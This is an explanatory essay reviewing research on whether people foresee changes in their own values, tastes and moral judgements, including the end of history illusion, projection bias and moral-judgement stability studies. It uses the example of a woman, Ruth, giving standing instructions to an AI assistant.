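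This overlaps with the finding about direction more than it may appear to. The students predicted an average rise of about 5.7 points, while the average real change was close to zero. If every student had predicted a rise of 5.7, the decliners would have been wrong by 18 points and the improvers by 7. Uniform optimism, combined with changes that nobody foresaw, would therefore produce much the same pattern. However, the decliners did predict less improvement than the improvers, so some of them may have had some sense that they would decline.

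The finding that people overpredict improvement is better supported than the finding that they underpredict change, because Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to it. When people are unsure which direction they will change in, their best guesses should still be right on average, and these guesses were too high. "Improvement" here means improvement by people's current standards. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers used each graduating student's own view of which changes would be improvements. If the result carries over to Ruth, she is most likely to overlook the changes she would currently regret. At 30 she can easily picture herself becoming more generous, but she may find it harder to picture caring less about strangers, which is the change that would put her at odds with her own instruction.

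### How noise looks like change

Another weakness of the −0.72 gap is that questionnaire answers vary from day to day even if the person stays the same, which inflates "actual" absolute change. A similar problem arises when people answer the same moral question twice.

Suppose Ruth's true score for conscientiousness is 60 in January and still 60 in December. Each time she rates herself on the slider, she is equally likely to land 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Half the time the two errors match and her recorded score stays the same. Otherwise it rises or falls by 20. Her recorded absolute change is therefore 10 points on average, though her true score hasn't changed. If she predicted no change, she was right, but the researchers will find that she underpredicted change by an average of 10 points.

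The rises and falls cancel, so the average directional change over many people like her is zero, which is correct. If everybody really improved by 5 points, half the records would show +5, a quarter +25 and a quarter −15. The average directional change would still be correct, at 5, but the average absolute change would be 12.5.

Predicted changes contain much less of this noise, because people make their predictions in the same sitting as their current ratings. If Ruth rates her present self at 70 when 60 would be right, she will probably start from 70 when she predicts next year's score. The same applies to recalled ratings, which could explain why the students in Molouki and colleagues' panels seemed to underestimate past change as well as future change.

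The size of the distortion depends on how reliable the questionnaire is. Let $r$ be the correlation between two sets of scores taken so close together that nobody has really changed, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{average recorded absolute change} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}\,\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

Molouki and colleagues report correlations between scores taken two weeks apart in a separate sample of 215 people. For their five-item personality measure, $r$ was 0.795, so people who stayed the same would appear to change by about half a standard deviation. For their ten-item measure, $r$ was 0.923, and the apparent change would be about 0.31 standard deviations.

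The ten-item scale was also the only one of the six measures that did not show the general pattern of underestimated change. One would expect this if noise accounted for a good part of the effect elsewhere. The short interval can't easily explain the exception, since the other measures showed the pattern over the same four months. This was a single result, and Molouki and colleagues say the discrepancy between the two scales needs more investigation. It is still awkward for the original claim, because Quoidbach and colleagues used the ten-item scale to measure personality.

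Measurement noise also weakens the comparison with MIDUS. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and people's true scores correlate at 0.65 over ten years, their recorded scores will correlate at about $0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52$. Quoidbach and colleagues took a correlation of 0.52 from MIDUS, and their participants' predictions implied one of 0.65. The reliability of 0.8 is an assumption, and the match is partly coincidence. But the published figures are compatible with people predicting the amount of change almost exactly and exaggerating it when they look back.

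### Britain, China, Japan and the United States

Later cross-cultural work also suggests that memory plays a part. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) put similar questions to students in Britain and in Macau, China. Asked directly how much their values had changed or would change, on a scale from 1 to 7, the British students averaged 5.10 for the past ten years and 3.83 for the next ten, while the Chinese students averaged 4.68 and 4.67. The same contrast appeared for personality and for the person as a whole.

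Guo and Spina also calculated change from separate ratings of ten values. On this measure, the British and Chinese students anticipated almost the same amount of change (1.09 and 1.10 points), but the British remembered more past change (1.61 points, compared with 1.18 for the Chinese). Guo and Spina suggest that people judge how much they have changed partly by how distant the past feels, and the British students felt more distant from their selves of ten years ago than the Chinese did. If this explanation is right, Western participants may overestimate past change instead of underestimating future change, but the researchers had no record of actual change to test this.

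Unlike the original study, theirs compared the past and future decades of people of the same age, and most of the students were about 20. The British students may have remembered more change than they expected because people change more between 10 and 20 than between 20 and 30. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* gives this reading some support. Its participants, aged 18 to 40, thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect either trait to change over the next ten. According to a meta-analysis it cites, openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age, so the asymmetry was roughly accurate. But age alone can't explain why the Chinese students showed no asymmetry, and the British pattern persisted when Guo and Spina asked about only the past year and the next year.

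*We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two studies in which Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Americans with Japanese people. In the first, of about 5,000 middle-aged people, both groups said their life satisfaction, family relationships and work had changed more in the past than they would in the future. The gap was wider for the Americans, who also tended to remember their earlier lives as worse. The second study, of just over 1,600 people, found a similar difference for personality, and people who felt they knew themselves well predicted less change. Nobody followed up to see whether they were right, so Ruth's confidence that she knows her own mind is, for now, a weak reason to expect it to stay the same.

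*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 887 Americans about how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents ranked personality traits among the most stable. But in estimates from eight long-running panels in four countries, with 166,971 participants, personality traits changed on average about as much as self-esteem, income and life satisfaction, and sometimes more. Since the survey asked about people in general, respondents can't have overestimated stability only because they were fond of their present selves. The result is weak evidence about whether any one person can forecast her own life.

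### How much adult values move

Values are distinct from personality, and until recently researchers had little evidence on how values change in the same adults over long periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) notes that only a handful of studies had followed adults, most for three years or less.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels. One followed 1,209 highly educated supporters of the peace movement for 18 years, from an average age of 28. The other drew on 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years, from an average age of 21. Values kept changing up to about 40, though more slowly than in youth. As people aged, they placed more value on concern for others, security, conformity and tradition, and less on power and achievement. People in the general population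 also came to value novelty and independence less, while among supporters of the peace movement the importance of these values followed a curve.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They found most of the change in values in the youngest generation and none in the oldest, born before the Second World War. The correlation between a person's ordering of nine values in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for Baby Boomers. A later Dutch study, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), covered 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years and found that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood.

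The correlations are lower than they would be with perfect measurement. Leijen and colleagues report how well people kept their places relative to one another on each value. The average correlation was 0.532 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.441 between 2008 and 2020. If the questionnaire were exact, people would have reshuffled drastically in the first year and then hardly moved for eleven more. It's more plausible that most of the first drop is noise. A simple model gives a rough correction. Let $k$ be the reliability of the answers and $s$ the correlation between people's true positions in one year and the next. The recorded correlation after $t$ years is then

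$$\rho(t) = k\,s^{t}$$

The two figures imply $k \approx 0.54$ and $s \approx 0.98$, so people's true positions would correlate at about 0.8 over the whole 12 years. The model also predicts a correlation of 0.51 over three years, close to the recorded 0.525. However, it does not distinguish passing moods from mistakes in answering. It also assumes that change proceeds at a constant rate, but differences between generations make this doubtful.

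Even with a correlation of 0.8 over 12 years, the typical person would shift by about half a standard deviation relative to everyone else, if scores are bell-shaped. Someone who began in the middle of the population on the importance of security might end up valuing it more, or less, than about two-thirds of people do. Ruth wants her assistant to follow the instructions she gave at 30 until she is 60, and people's values are still changing at 30.

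Broad values also differ from the specific questions Ruth's assistant has to decide. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tracked values alongside attitudes to particular issues, including euthanasia. Both were fairly stable but drifted over time. Changes in values were only weakly linked to later changes in attitudes, with the fewest links for attitudes to foreigners and to euthanasia. An assistant that noticed Ruth caring more about tradition and security would have learned little about whether she still stood by her medical directive.

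Averages can also hide changes in individuals. In the panels that Wright and colleagues combined, people went to church almost exactly as often on average at 90 as at 15, but this would also be true if equal numbers had found religion and lost it. None of these panel studies of values compares the changes with what participants expected at the start. Among the studies covered here, only those of students checked people's predictions against their own later answers, and those predictions were for at most a year ahead.

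## Why people read present wants into the future

The students who predicted their own ratings had up to a year in which to change, but people also misjudge what they will want next week, when the only difference may be how hungry they are. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) argues that nearly all such mistakes follow one pattern, called projection bias. People usually know the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the amount, so their predictions are too close to what they want now. The end of history illusion, if it is real, could be the same bias over ten years, but the short-term bias is much easier to test because an experimenter can question people before or after a meal.

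### The formula

Let $u(c,s)$ be the utility, or value to the person, of having $c$ when she is in state $s$. The state covers whatever affects her tastes, such as hunger, habit or mood. She is now in state $s'$ and wants to know what $c$ will be worth to her later, in state $s$. Loewenstein and colleagues write her prediction as

$$\tilde u(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

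where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts her later tastes correctly, and at 1 she expects them to be the same as today's.

Suppose a snack is worth 8 to Ruth when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her $\alpha$ is 0.5. After lunch, someone offers to sell her a snack for 6, to be eaten later that afternoon, when she will be hungry. She predicts that it will be worth $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$ and refuses, though she would gladly pay 6 once she was hungry. She can also make the opposite mistake. If she is hungry when she orders a snack for after tomorrow's lunch, she again predicts 5, so she will pay 4 for a snack that will be worth only 2 to her when she is full.

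The same arithmetic applies to her instruction about jobs. Suppose that at 30 she scores a year on site at 8 and a year in management at 3, and that at 50 she will score them at 4 and 7. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, she predicts 6 for site work and 5 for management. She foresees that she will like site work less and management more, but she still expects to prefer site work, so she tells the assistant to turn down management jobs. Her predicted score for site work minus her predicted score for management is $5\alpha - 3(1-\alpha)$, or $8\alpha - 3$, so she gets the ranking wrong whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.375.

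The formula uses one $\alpha$ for every kind of state. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that this is too strict as a general definition, since it implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining both conditions. They also assume that people foresee the state itself, so Ruth knows that her knees will hurt at 50 and only underestimates how much this will reduce her enjoyment of ladders. They add that it would make little difference if people misjudged the state instead.

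A person who has a single chance to buy something durable is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. If she can buy on any day, and returning the thing is harder than buying it, she will tend to buy too much, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough. A standing instruction carries the same risk for Ruth, because she can sign it on any evening and it takes effect when she can no longer speak to withdraw it.

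### Snacks and mugs

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts) for delivery a week later. The researchers approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them at which of those times the snack would arrive. That made four groups of 50. The percentages choosing junk food were:

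| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

People did allow for their future appetite, since the percentages in each row fall from left to right. But their present appetite also affected the choice, although it would be gone long before the snack arrived. If the two groups whose appetite would be the same both times show people's true tastes, then full people choosing for a hungry afternoon should have reached 78%, but they reached only 56%.

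Treating the percentages as utilities gives a rough estimate of $\alpha$. For people who were full but expected to be hungry, $56 = (1-\alpha)\,78 + \alpha\,26$, so $\alpha$ is about 0.42. For people who were hungry but expected to be full, it is about 0.31. The share of people choosing crisps isn't a utility, so these figures indicate only that the bias was substantial but far from total.

The second half of the experiment complicates this. Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again a week later, and most people who had ordered fruit switched to junk food. The switching rates in the paper imply that about 90% of the people who were hungry at that point took junk food, as did about 76% of those who were full. Among people who had been hungry when they ordered for a time when they would be full, only 42% had ordered junk food. The formula predicts that this figure would fall between 76%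 and 90%, but it was far below both.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to self-control. The group that was full on both occasions already knew how it feels to be full, yet its share of junk food rose from 26% to about 70%. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette and know how much they want it. This is plausible, but it means that the evidence for projection bias depends on first deciding which choice reveals the true taste. The table fits the formula well if that is the choice people make a week ahead, but if it is the choice they make with the chocolate in front of them, hungry people erred in the opposite direction from the one projection bias predicts.

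Studies of selling prices avoid the problem of temptation. People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people predict this change. They showed students a mug with the university's logo and had about half of them imagine owning it and mark, for each of 40 sums from 25 cents to $10, whether they would keep the mug or trade it for the money. Then they gave every student a mug and had them all make the same choices for real. At Carnegie Mellon University, 14 students predicted that they would sell for $3.73 on average, but minutes later they wanted $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the figures were $3.27 and $4.56. Students who hadn't made a prediction first asked for somewhat more, $6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh, perhaps because they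 had no earlier figure to stay close to.

Nobody in that experiment had a reason to predict carefully. In a second one, with 106 students in executive classes, some people named a selling price before a coin toss that gave them an even chance of a mug, and the price would bind them if they won. They averaged $4.16. People who already had a mug wanted $5.96, and people without one, choosing between a mug and cash, valued it at $4.05. Loewenstein and Adler measured the bias by how much of the distance between the last two figures people failed to foresee:

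$$\frac{5.96 - 4.16}{5.96 - 4.05} \approx 0.94$$

If the same formula applies to prices, this ratio is $\alpha$, and its value suggests that people foresaw almost none of their future attachment. But the groups were small, and a rough 95% range based on the paper's standard errors extends down to about 0.5. The mug and snack results are therefore compatible with a moderate bias, or with biases of quite different sizes in different domains.

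Ellenberg's objection to the end of history studies has little force here, because the predicted prices were too low on average.

People make this mistake even though they have acquired and lost things many times. Loewenstein and Adler suggest that they seldom learn from it because they notice their attachment only when they are about to lose the object, and because they forget what they thought of it before. People make a similar mistake about curiosity. A 2000 draft by Loewenstein and colleagues describes an experiment in which people chose between a candy bar and the answers to a geography quiz. Those who chose before attempting the questions were more likely to take the candy than those who chose afterwards. Ruth has far less experience of turning 50 than of being curious, so she may find it even harder to predict what she will want then.

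### Weather and what people buy

Mail-order records allow a test outside the laboratory. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied orders and returns of cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95 percent. The returns are better evidence than the orders, because a cold day might remind people that they need a coat, but that reminder gives them no obvious reason to send it back.

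The pattern also appears in much larger purchases. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* uses data from more than forty million vehicle transactions and reports that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people choose a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026), a systematic review of biases in decisions about the future, cites studies in which sunny weather led people to buy more outdoor cinema tickets and to install solar panels.

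None of this evidence isolates the mechanism in the formula. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that shops sold more air conditioners on hot days, but also that buyers searched less before choosing and ended up with less efficient models. It offers memory and attention as an explanation. Heat may remind people of air conditioning and make them hurry, without giving them any false belief about how they will feel in October. Hurried shoppers would presumably return more coats too. The field studies are strong evidence that present conditions affect long-term choices, but weaker evidence that this happens because people misjudge their future tastes.

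### Illness and treatment

Ruth's medical directive depends on how bad she thinks dependence would be, and healthy people tend to rate serious illness as worse than patients do. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study that compared quality-of-life ratings for long-term dialysis, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who weren't patients predicted 0.39, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues' 2002 working paper gives a similar comparison for a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. Outsiders predicted 0.80, while patients reported 0.92.

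Patients and outsiders may use the scale differently. A patient might rate her life 0.56 because she is comparing it with her worst month in hospital. Loewenstein and colleagues take this worry seriously but give reasons to think it doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups' ratings. Making the scale more precise widened the gap in one study, and getting outsiders to think about how people adapt narrowed it in another. Researchers have also followed the same people over time. They asked patients waiting for a kidney how good life would be in a year with and without a transplant, then asked a year later how good it was. Those who received a kidney had expected to feel better than they did, and those who didn't had expected to feel worse.

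The kidney patients erred in both directions, as we would expect if people underestimate how much they will get used to either outcome. This suggests that Ruth may be overestimating how miserable she would be if she depended on others. She still might not want the treatment, because she might rate such a life at 0.6 and object to it on principle.

Wishes about treatment also change with circumstances. Ditto, Jacobson and colleagues (2006), in *Context Changes Choices*, asked older adults about life-sustaining treatment at a routine interview, soon after a hospital stay, and again some months later. Just after the stay, people wanted such treatment less, especially resuscitation and artificial feeding, but they later returned to roughly their earlier views. Because the change didn't last, it looks more like a temporary state that people read into an imagined future than something they learned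 about what treatment involves. A directive signed just after the stay would preserve that temporary preference.

Over longer periods, these wishes are fairly stable for most people. The systematic review *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) found 24 articles with enough data to calculate stability. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Hospital patients and seriously ill people were generally more consistent than older people without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Ruth's directive is a refusal, so the last finding gives some reason to expect her preference to last. But she is healthy and 30, and no study of this kind covers a period close to the one she has in mind. Whether she will still agree with her directive is also a separate question from whether it should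 bind her later self.

Asking someone close to Ruth doesn't remove the bias. Gülüm Taş and colleagues describe a study in which older people relied heavily on their own wishes when judging what end-of-life treatment their partners would want. *Failures in Forecasting* found a similar tendency in an experiment on tedious work. People projected their own current tastes onto other workers even though their situations plainly differed. A healthy husband deciding for Ruth could therefore make the same mistake about dependence that she made at 30.

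### Decisions that stay open

Researchers most often propose a cooling-off period, so that a passing state can fade before a decision becomes final. Gülüm Taş and colleagues report that after South Korea introduced one, 9% of couples who had applied for divorce changed their minds, though they add that it still needs testing in other settings. For an assistant, the natural equivalent would be to let Ruth revise any instruction whenever she likes.

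In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied people in a photography course who chose which of their own prints to keep. Those who could change their minds afterwards liked their prints less than those who could not. Photographers asked to predict how much they would like their prints did not expect this option to make any difference. In a further study, most participants wanted the chance to change their minds, even though having it interfered with the process by which people normally become satisfied with their choices.

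The trouble came from keeping the decision open after it was made, so this doesn't count against waiting before deciding. But it does cast doubt on the idea that Ruth's later satisfaction is already settled and only has to be forecast. How much a photographer liked a print depended partly on the terms of the choice, which somebody else had set. An assistant that reminded Ruth every month that she could still leave site work might make her less content with it than one that didn't keep raising the subject.

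### What the formula needs

To say that someone mispredicted, one needs the correct value, $u(c,s)$. The 2002 working paper states explicitly that projection bias yields no predictions until someone specifies how true tastes change. In the experiments, researchers can do this fairly easily by observing what hungry people choose or what owners charge.

Suppose instead that Ruth is predicting her giving at 55, and that a gift to her town is worth 3 to her now. If the assistant lets the town's appeals through, the gift will be worth 9 to her by then, and if it blocks them, the gift will still be worth 3. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, she predicts 6 if the appeals get through and 3 if they are blocked. The 6 is too low, and a good psychologist could correct it to 9. Ruth would then know what the gift would be worth to her in either case, but not what it will be worth to her at 55, because that depends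 on what the assistant does.

The usual way to handle uncertainty is to average. If $p$ is the chance that the appeals reach her, the expected value of the gift is $9p + 3(1-p)$. This may be a sensible estimate for an outside observer, but the assistant controls $p$, so it can make the answer anything from 3 to 9 and be right each time. If Ruth at 55 finds the town and the nets on a par, no single number for each gift will represent her view, so there is no correct value to check her forecast against.

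## Moral judgements over time: telling change from noise

The obvious way to check any of Ruth's forecasts about her values is to ask her later what she values. But people sometimes answer the same moral question differently, even within a week. If Ruth chooses nets on Monday and the town on Friday, she may have changed her mind, or she may find the two so close that she could choose either on any day. An assistant should probably follow her new answer if she has changed her mind, but otherwise it would be reacting to chance.

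Keswani and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen and how they affect an AI model that learns from the answers. Their participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In an earlier study, Boerstler and colleagues asked each participant questions of this kind in ten sessions over two weeks, but they had fewer than 50 participants. They found that people were less consistent on the cases where they disagreed more with one another.

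### The kidney experiment

Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes, with roughly two days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that people wouldn't recognise these pairs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 did so in all five.

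In the two easiest repeated pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of these hard pairs, one patient had waited nine years, could work 40 hours a week after the transplant and had no violent convictions. The other had waited seven years and had two convictions, but had four children instead of two and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

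The researchers calculated each person's response stability, the share of their answers to a repeated pair that match their most common answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

A rate of 20% means more inconsistency than it may seem to. If Ruth departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, the chance that any two of her answers conflict is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$, or 32%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 38% over ten answers, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. People's rate of inconsistency on the hardest cases was therefore roughly half what random answers would produce.

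Six pairs can easily miss a change in how someone decides. Suppose Ruth favours the patient with more years to gain in the first session and the patient with more children in the fourth. If the same patient is ahead on both counts in a repeated pair, her answer to it won't change. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Let $p_{obs}$ be the share of pairs on which two models agree, and $p_{exp}$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Model stability is then

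$$\frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

If Ruth's models from the first and fourth sessions agree on 85% of pairs, and chance would give 50%, her model stability is $0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7$. Across participants, models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

### How much of this is change

Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than random noise, because people reversed themselves more often when they found a pair difficult, drew on more features, or took longer to answer. This shows that the reversals have something to do with how people decide, but not that anyone's view changed.

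In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.75 between two patients' scores gives about a 6% chance of picking the lower-scoring one, and a gap of 1.4 gives about 20%. Someone whose scores never change, and who makes the same kind of random error throughout, could therefore produce the whole range of averages the researchers found. Their measure of difficulty is also partly circular, because it depends on weights fitted to the same person's other answers. Erratic answers lead to small weights, which make every pair look difficult.

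The session models have a similar weakness. A set of sixty choices includes some accidental ones, so two models of a person who hasn't changed will still differ. But accidental choices should reduce agreement about as much after two days as after eight, so the fall in agreement over time is better evidence of real change than the reversals are. The fall is small, and practice may explain part of it, because the longest gaps always compare an early session with a late one.

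The response stability score combines reversals within a session and reversals between sessions. Separating them could better distinguish change from noise. Each repeated pair appeared twice in a session, so reversals within a session give an estimate of noise, and any additional reversals between sessions would suggest change.

Kidney cases may not be unusual. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared judgements about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save others, with answers to two general questionnaires about morality. All three were similarly stable, and the changes that did occur were hard to explain.

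### Simplifying, wavering and learning

To look for explanations, Keswani and colleagues split the sample at the median on the stability of people's answers and on the stability of their models. Most people were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153). Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had unstable answers but stable models.

Over the sessions, the people with stable answers tended to base their choices more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. This might be mental fatigue, in which case an AI system should arguably keep to their earlier judgements, made when they were weighing everything. Or they may have worked out which features they cared about by making many choices, in which case the system should favour their later ones. Ordinary tiredness seems an unlikely cause, since people had about two days to recover between sessions,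 but they could still have been bored by the time they reached the two-hundredth pair.

The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models used many features throughout, and there is little sign that their views changed. If Ruth were one of them, an assistant that gave extra weight to her latest answer would keep switching sides for no reason. It would do better to use a training method that tolerates noisy answers, or to show her that she has answered the same question both ways and ask what she wants done.

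The people who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and the importance of each feature shifted between sessions. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) in this group between the session number and the running total of these shifts, but a running total can only go up, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. These people also answered faster than the 55, which may mean they were careless. Or they may not have formed a view yet, in which case the researchers suggest showing them more cases and aligning the system with the view they eventually reach.

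Suppose Ruth sees the same pair of patients six times over three sessions and answers A, A, A, B, B, B. If she was learning what she thinks, the system should choose B. If she got bored and stopped reading carefully, it should choose A. If she was wavering because she finds the two almost equal, there is no change for the system to follow. If she is still making up her mind, it is too early to choose.

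More answers would help to rule out wavering. Among people who give each answer three times in a random order, one in ten will show a single clean switch by chance. With five of each, fewer than one in a hundred will. But a researcher can't distinguish boredom from learning by the choices alone, however many there are, if both lead Ruth to the same sequence of answers. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask for her reasons or change the conditions, for example by giving her a month off and seeing whether she goes back to weighing all eight features.

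Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons, but their participants' reports of what influenced them did not always match their choices. Those who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from actual choices among the people with the most stable answers, apparently because they claimed to use more features than they did. The differences between groups were only borderline significant and disappeared when the researchers used rankings or free descriptions instead of ratings.

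Knowing what caused a change in someone's values would not settle whether the change deserves respect, which depends on what makes a change of values legitimate. It is also harder than it sounds to separate learning from influence. If Ruth forms her view by working through 300 cases, whoever selects the cases influences the view that the system later treats as hers.

### What instability does to a model

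According to the experiment's summary, prediction error was "higher by 5-16%" for people with unstable judgements, meaning percentage points. The researchers trained personal neural networks, each on one person's answers, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's pooled answers. With one kind of personal network, the error rate was 16 points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With GPT-2 the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted less accurately than the personal networks for every group.

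A gap like this can arise without anyone's views changing, because noisy answers are hard to predict even on the day a person gives them. A better test is to train a model on one session and see whether it gets worse at predicting later ones. For the most unstable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four comparisons. For networks trained on the first session, the published regression implies that error rose by about one point or less each time the number of questions doubled. In the same regression, the gap between the most and least stable groups was about 10 points from the start. Over these two weeks, then, most of the difficulty in predicting unstable people was there from the start, and it increased only slightly with time.

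Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, and note that laypeople choosing between imaginary patients may not behave like doctors choosing between real ones. For Ruth's assistant, the result is mainly a warning about how to track her values. A system that rechecked them every few days would record many reversals, most of which might mean nothing. If it checked every five years, it could find a real change but could not tell from her choices alone whether she had reconsidered her earlier view or only grown tired of the question.

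### Predicting one's own moral code

Ruth might avoid some of this trouble if she could predict at 30 how her moral views will change. None of the studies covered here tests whether people can do this. A test would require recording the moral code someone expects to hold, then measuring the code they do hold some years later. The students in Molouki and colleagues' panels predicted their own ratings of broad values, but a person can keep rating kindness highly while changing her mind about whom she owes it to.

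Leach and Iyer (2023), in *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, offer a partial reason for the gap. Psychologists have mostly studied moral stability, and common concepts such as moral character imply that a person's morality stays fixed once it has developed. Leach and Iyer also describe how views could shift unexpectedly. A national sample of Americans judged the military's use of torture in the Middle East more justified when told that the practice was 40 years old than when told that it was new. Nobody in that study lived with the practice for 40 years, but the result suggests that Ruth could come to accept things she now condemns simply because they have gone on for so long.

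People seem to expect to become better. Some studies cited in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that people expected to improve over periods of six months to two years, though these studies looked at traits in general, such as politeness and laziness. Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen (2026), in *Morality across time*, asked people to describe past events and possible future events from their own lives. The imagined events had less moral content than the memories, but they more often showed the person doing something right.

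Expecting to behave better is different from expecting one's standards to change. In *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions*, Sjåstad and Baumeister (2019) asked 194 Norwegian students to rate from 0 to 10 how much they should suffer for harmful choices. Students thinking about the next five years averaged 6.85, and those thinking about the last five averaged 5.34. They also wanted more reward for future good deeds than for past ones. But they judged these future acts by their current standards, and nothing in the question prompted them to consider whether they would still hold those standards in five years.

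Other evidence suggests that people treat moral character as fairly fixed. In *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?*, participants' views of a wrongdoer's present character very strongly predicted their forecasts of that person's future character. Those who said character can change made much the same forecasts as those who said it can't. People may also feel little need to change morally. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which people were less keen to change moral traits such as honesty and fairness than traits such as anxiety.

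People who set out to change themselves can change more than they intended. *Moral Migration* (Hannikainen, Hudson and colleagues, 2020) followed 414 volunteers for 15 weeks, measuring their empathy and moral views weekly. Most wanted to become more empathic, especially by getting better at seeing other people's perspectives. Those who wanted this tended to improve faster than those who didn't, and their moral views drifted towards a typically liberal emphasis on care and fairness. William Chopik, one of the researchers, told MSUToday (2020), a Michigan State University news site, that the link between perspective-taking and this moral shift had surprised them.

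If the researchers didn't foresee the shift, many of the volunteers probably didn't either, although the study apparently measured what they wanted to become, not what they predicted. It also doesn't establish that trying to change caused the shift. People who want more empathy may already be becoming more empathetic, and may also rate themselves more generously once they have stated that goal. Still, it is a plausible example of choosing one change and getting another with it. Ruth might decide at 35 to become a better listener, succeed, and find that she no longer agrees with her instruction to ignore every appeal but one.

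### Expecting others to come round

People tend to expect other people's opinions to move towards their own. Rogers et al. (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and how they expected public opinion on each to change. Depending on the topic, between 64% and 91% expected it to move towards their own view. For example, 91% of those who favoured easier access to abortion expected more Americans to favour easier access in 20 years, compared with only 47% of those who favoured harder access.

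In a second study, with 602 people recruited online, supporters of Donald Trump predicted that 57% of such survey-takers would support him a year later, and his detractors predicted 29%. These averages are 28 points apart, so at least one was wrong by 14 points or more. The belief was strongest when people regarded their view as a matter of objective fact. Rogers et al. suggest that people think others will have time to discover the truth. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to expect her own view to change, since she believes she already knows the truth. But the studies asked only about other people, so this last point is an inference.

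Such a forecast can come true even if nobody comes round. Same-sex marriage was one of the nine topics, and support for it among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, according to the polling company Gallup. Some of that rise came from people changing their minds, and some from older opponents dying while younger supporters reached voting age. Let $n$ be the share of adults in 2021 who weren't yet in the adult population in 1996, $y$ the level of support among them, and $o$ the level among everyone else. Then

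$$0.70 = n\,y + (1-n)\,o$$

Suppose $n$ is 0.45, which is roughly right given the ages of American adults. Even if every newcomer supported same-sex marriage, $o$ would have to be about 45%. If 80% of them did, it would be about 62%. The older group's support in 1996 was probably a little above the national 27%, because those who have died since were mostly the oldest. Even if it was as high as a third, at least 12 in 100 of its members must have moved from opposition or indecision to support, and probably many more did.

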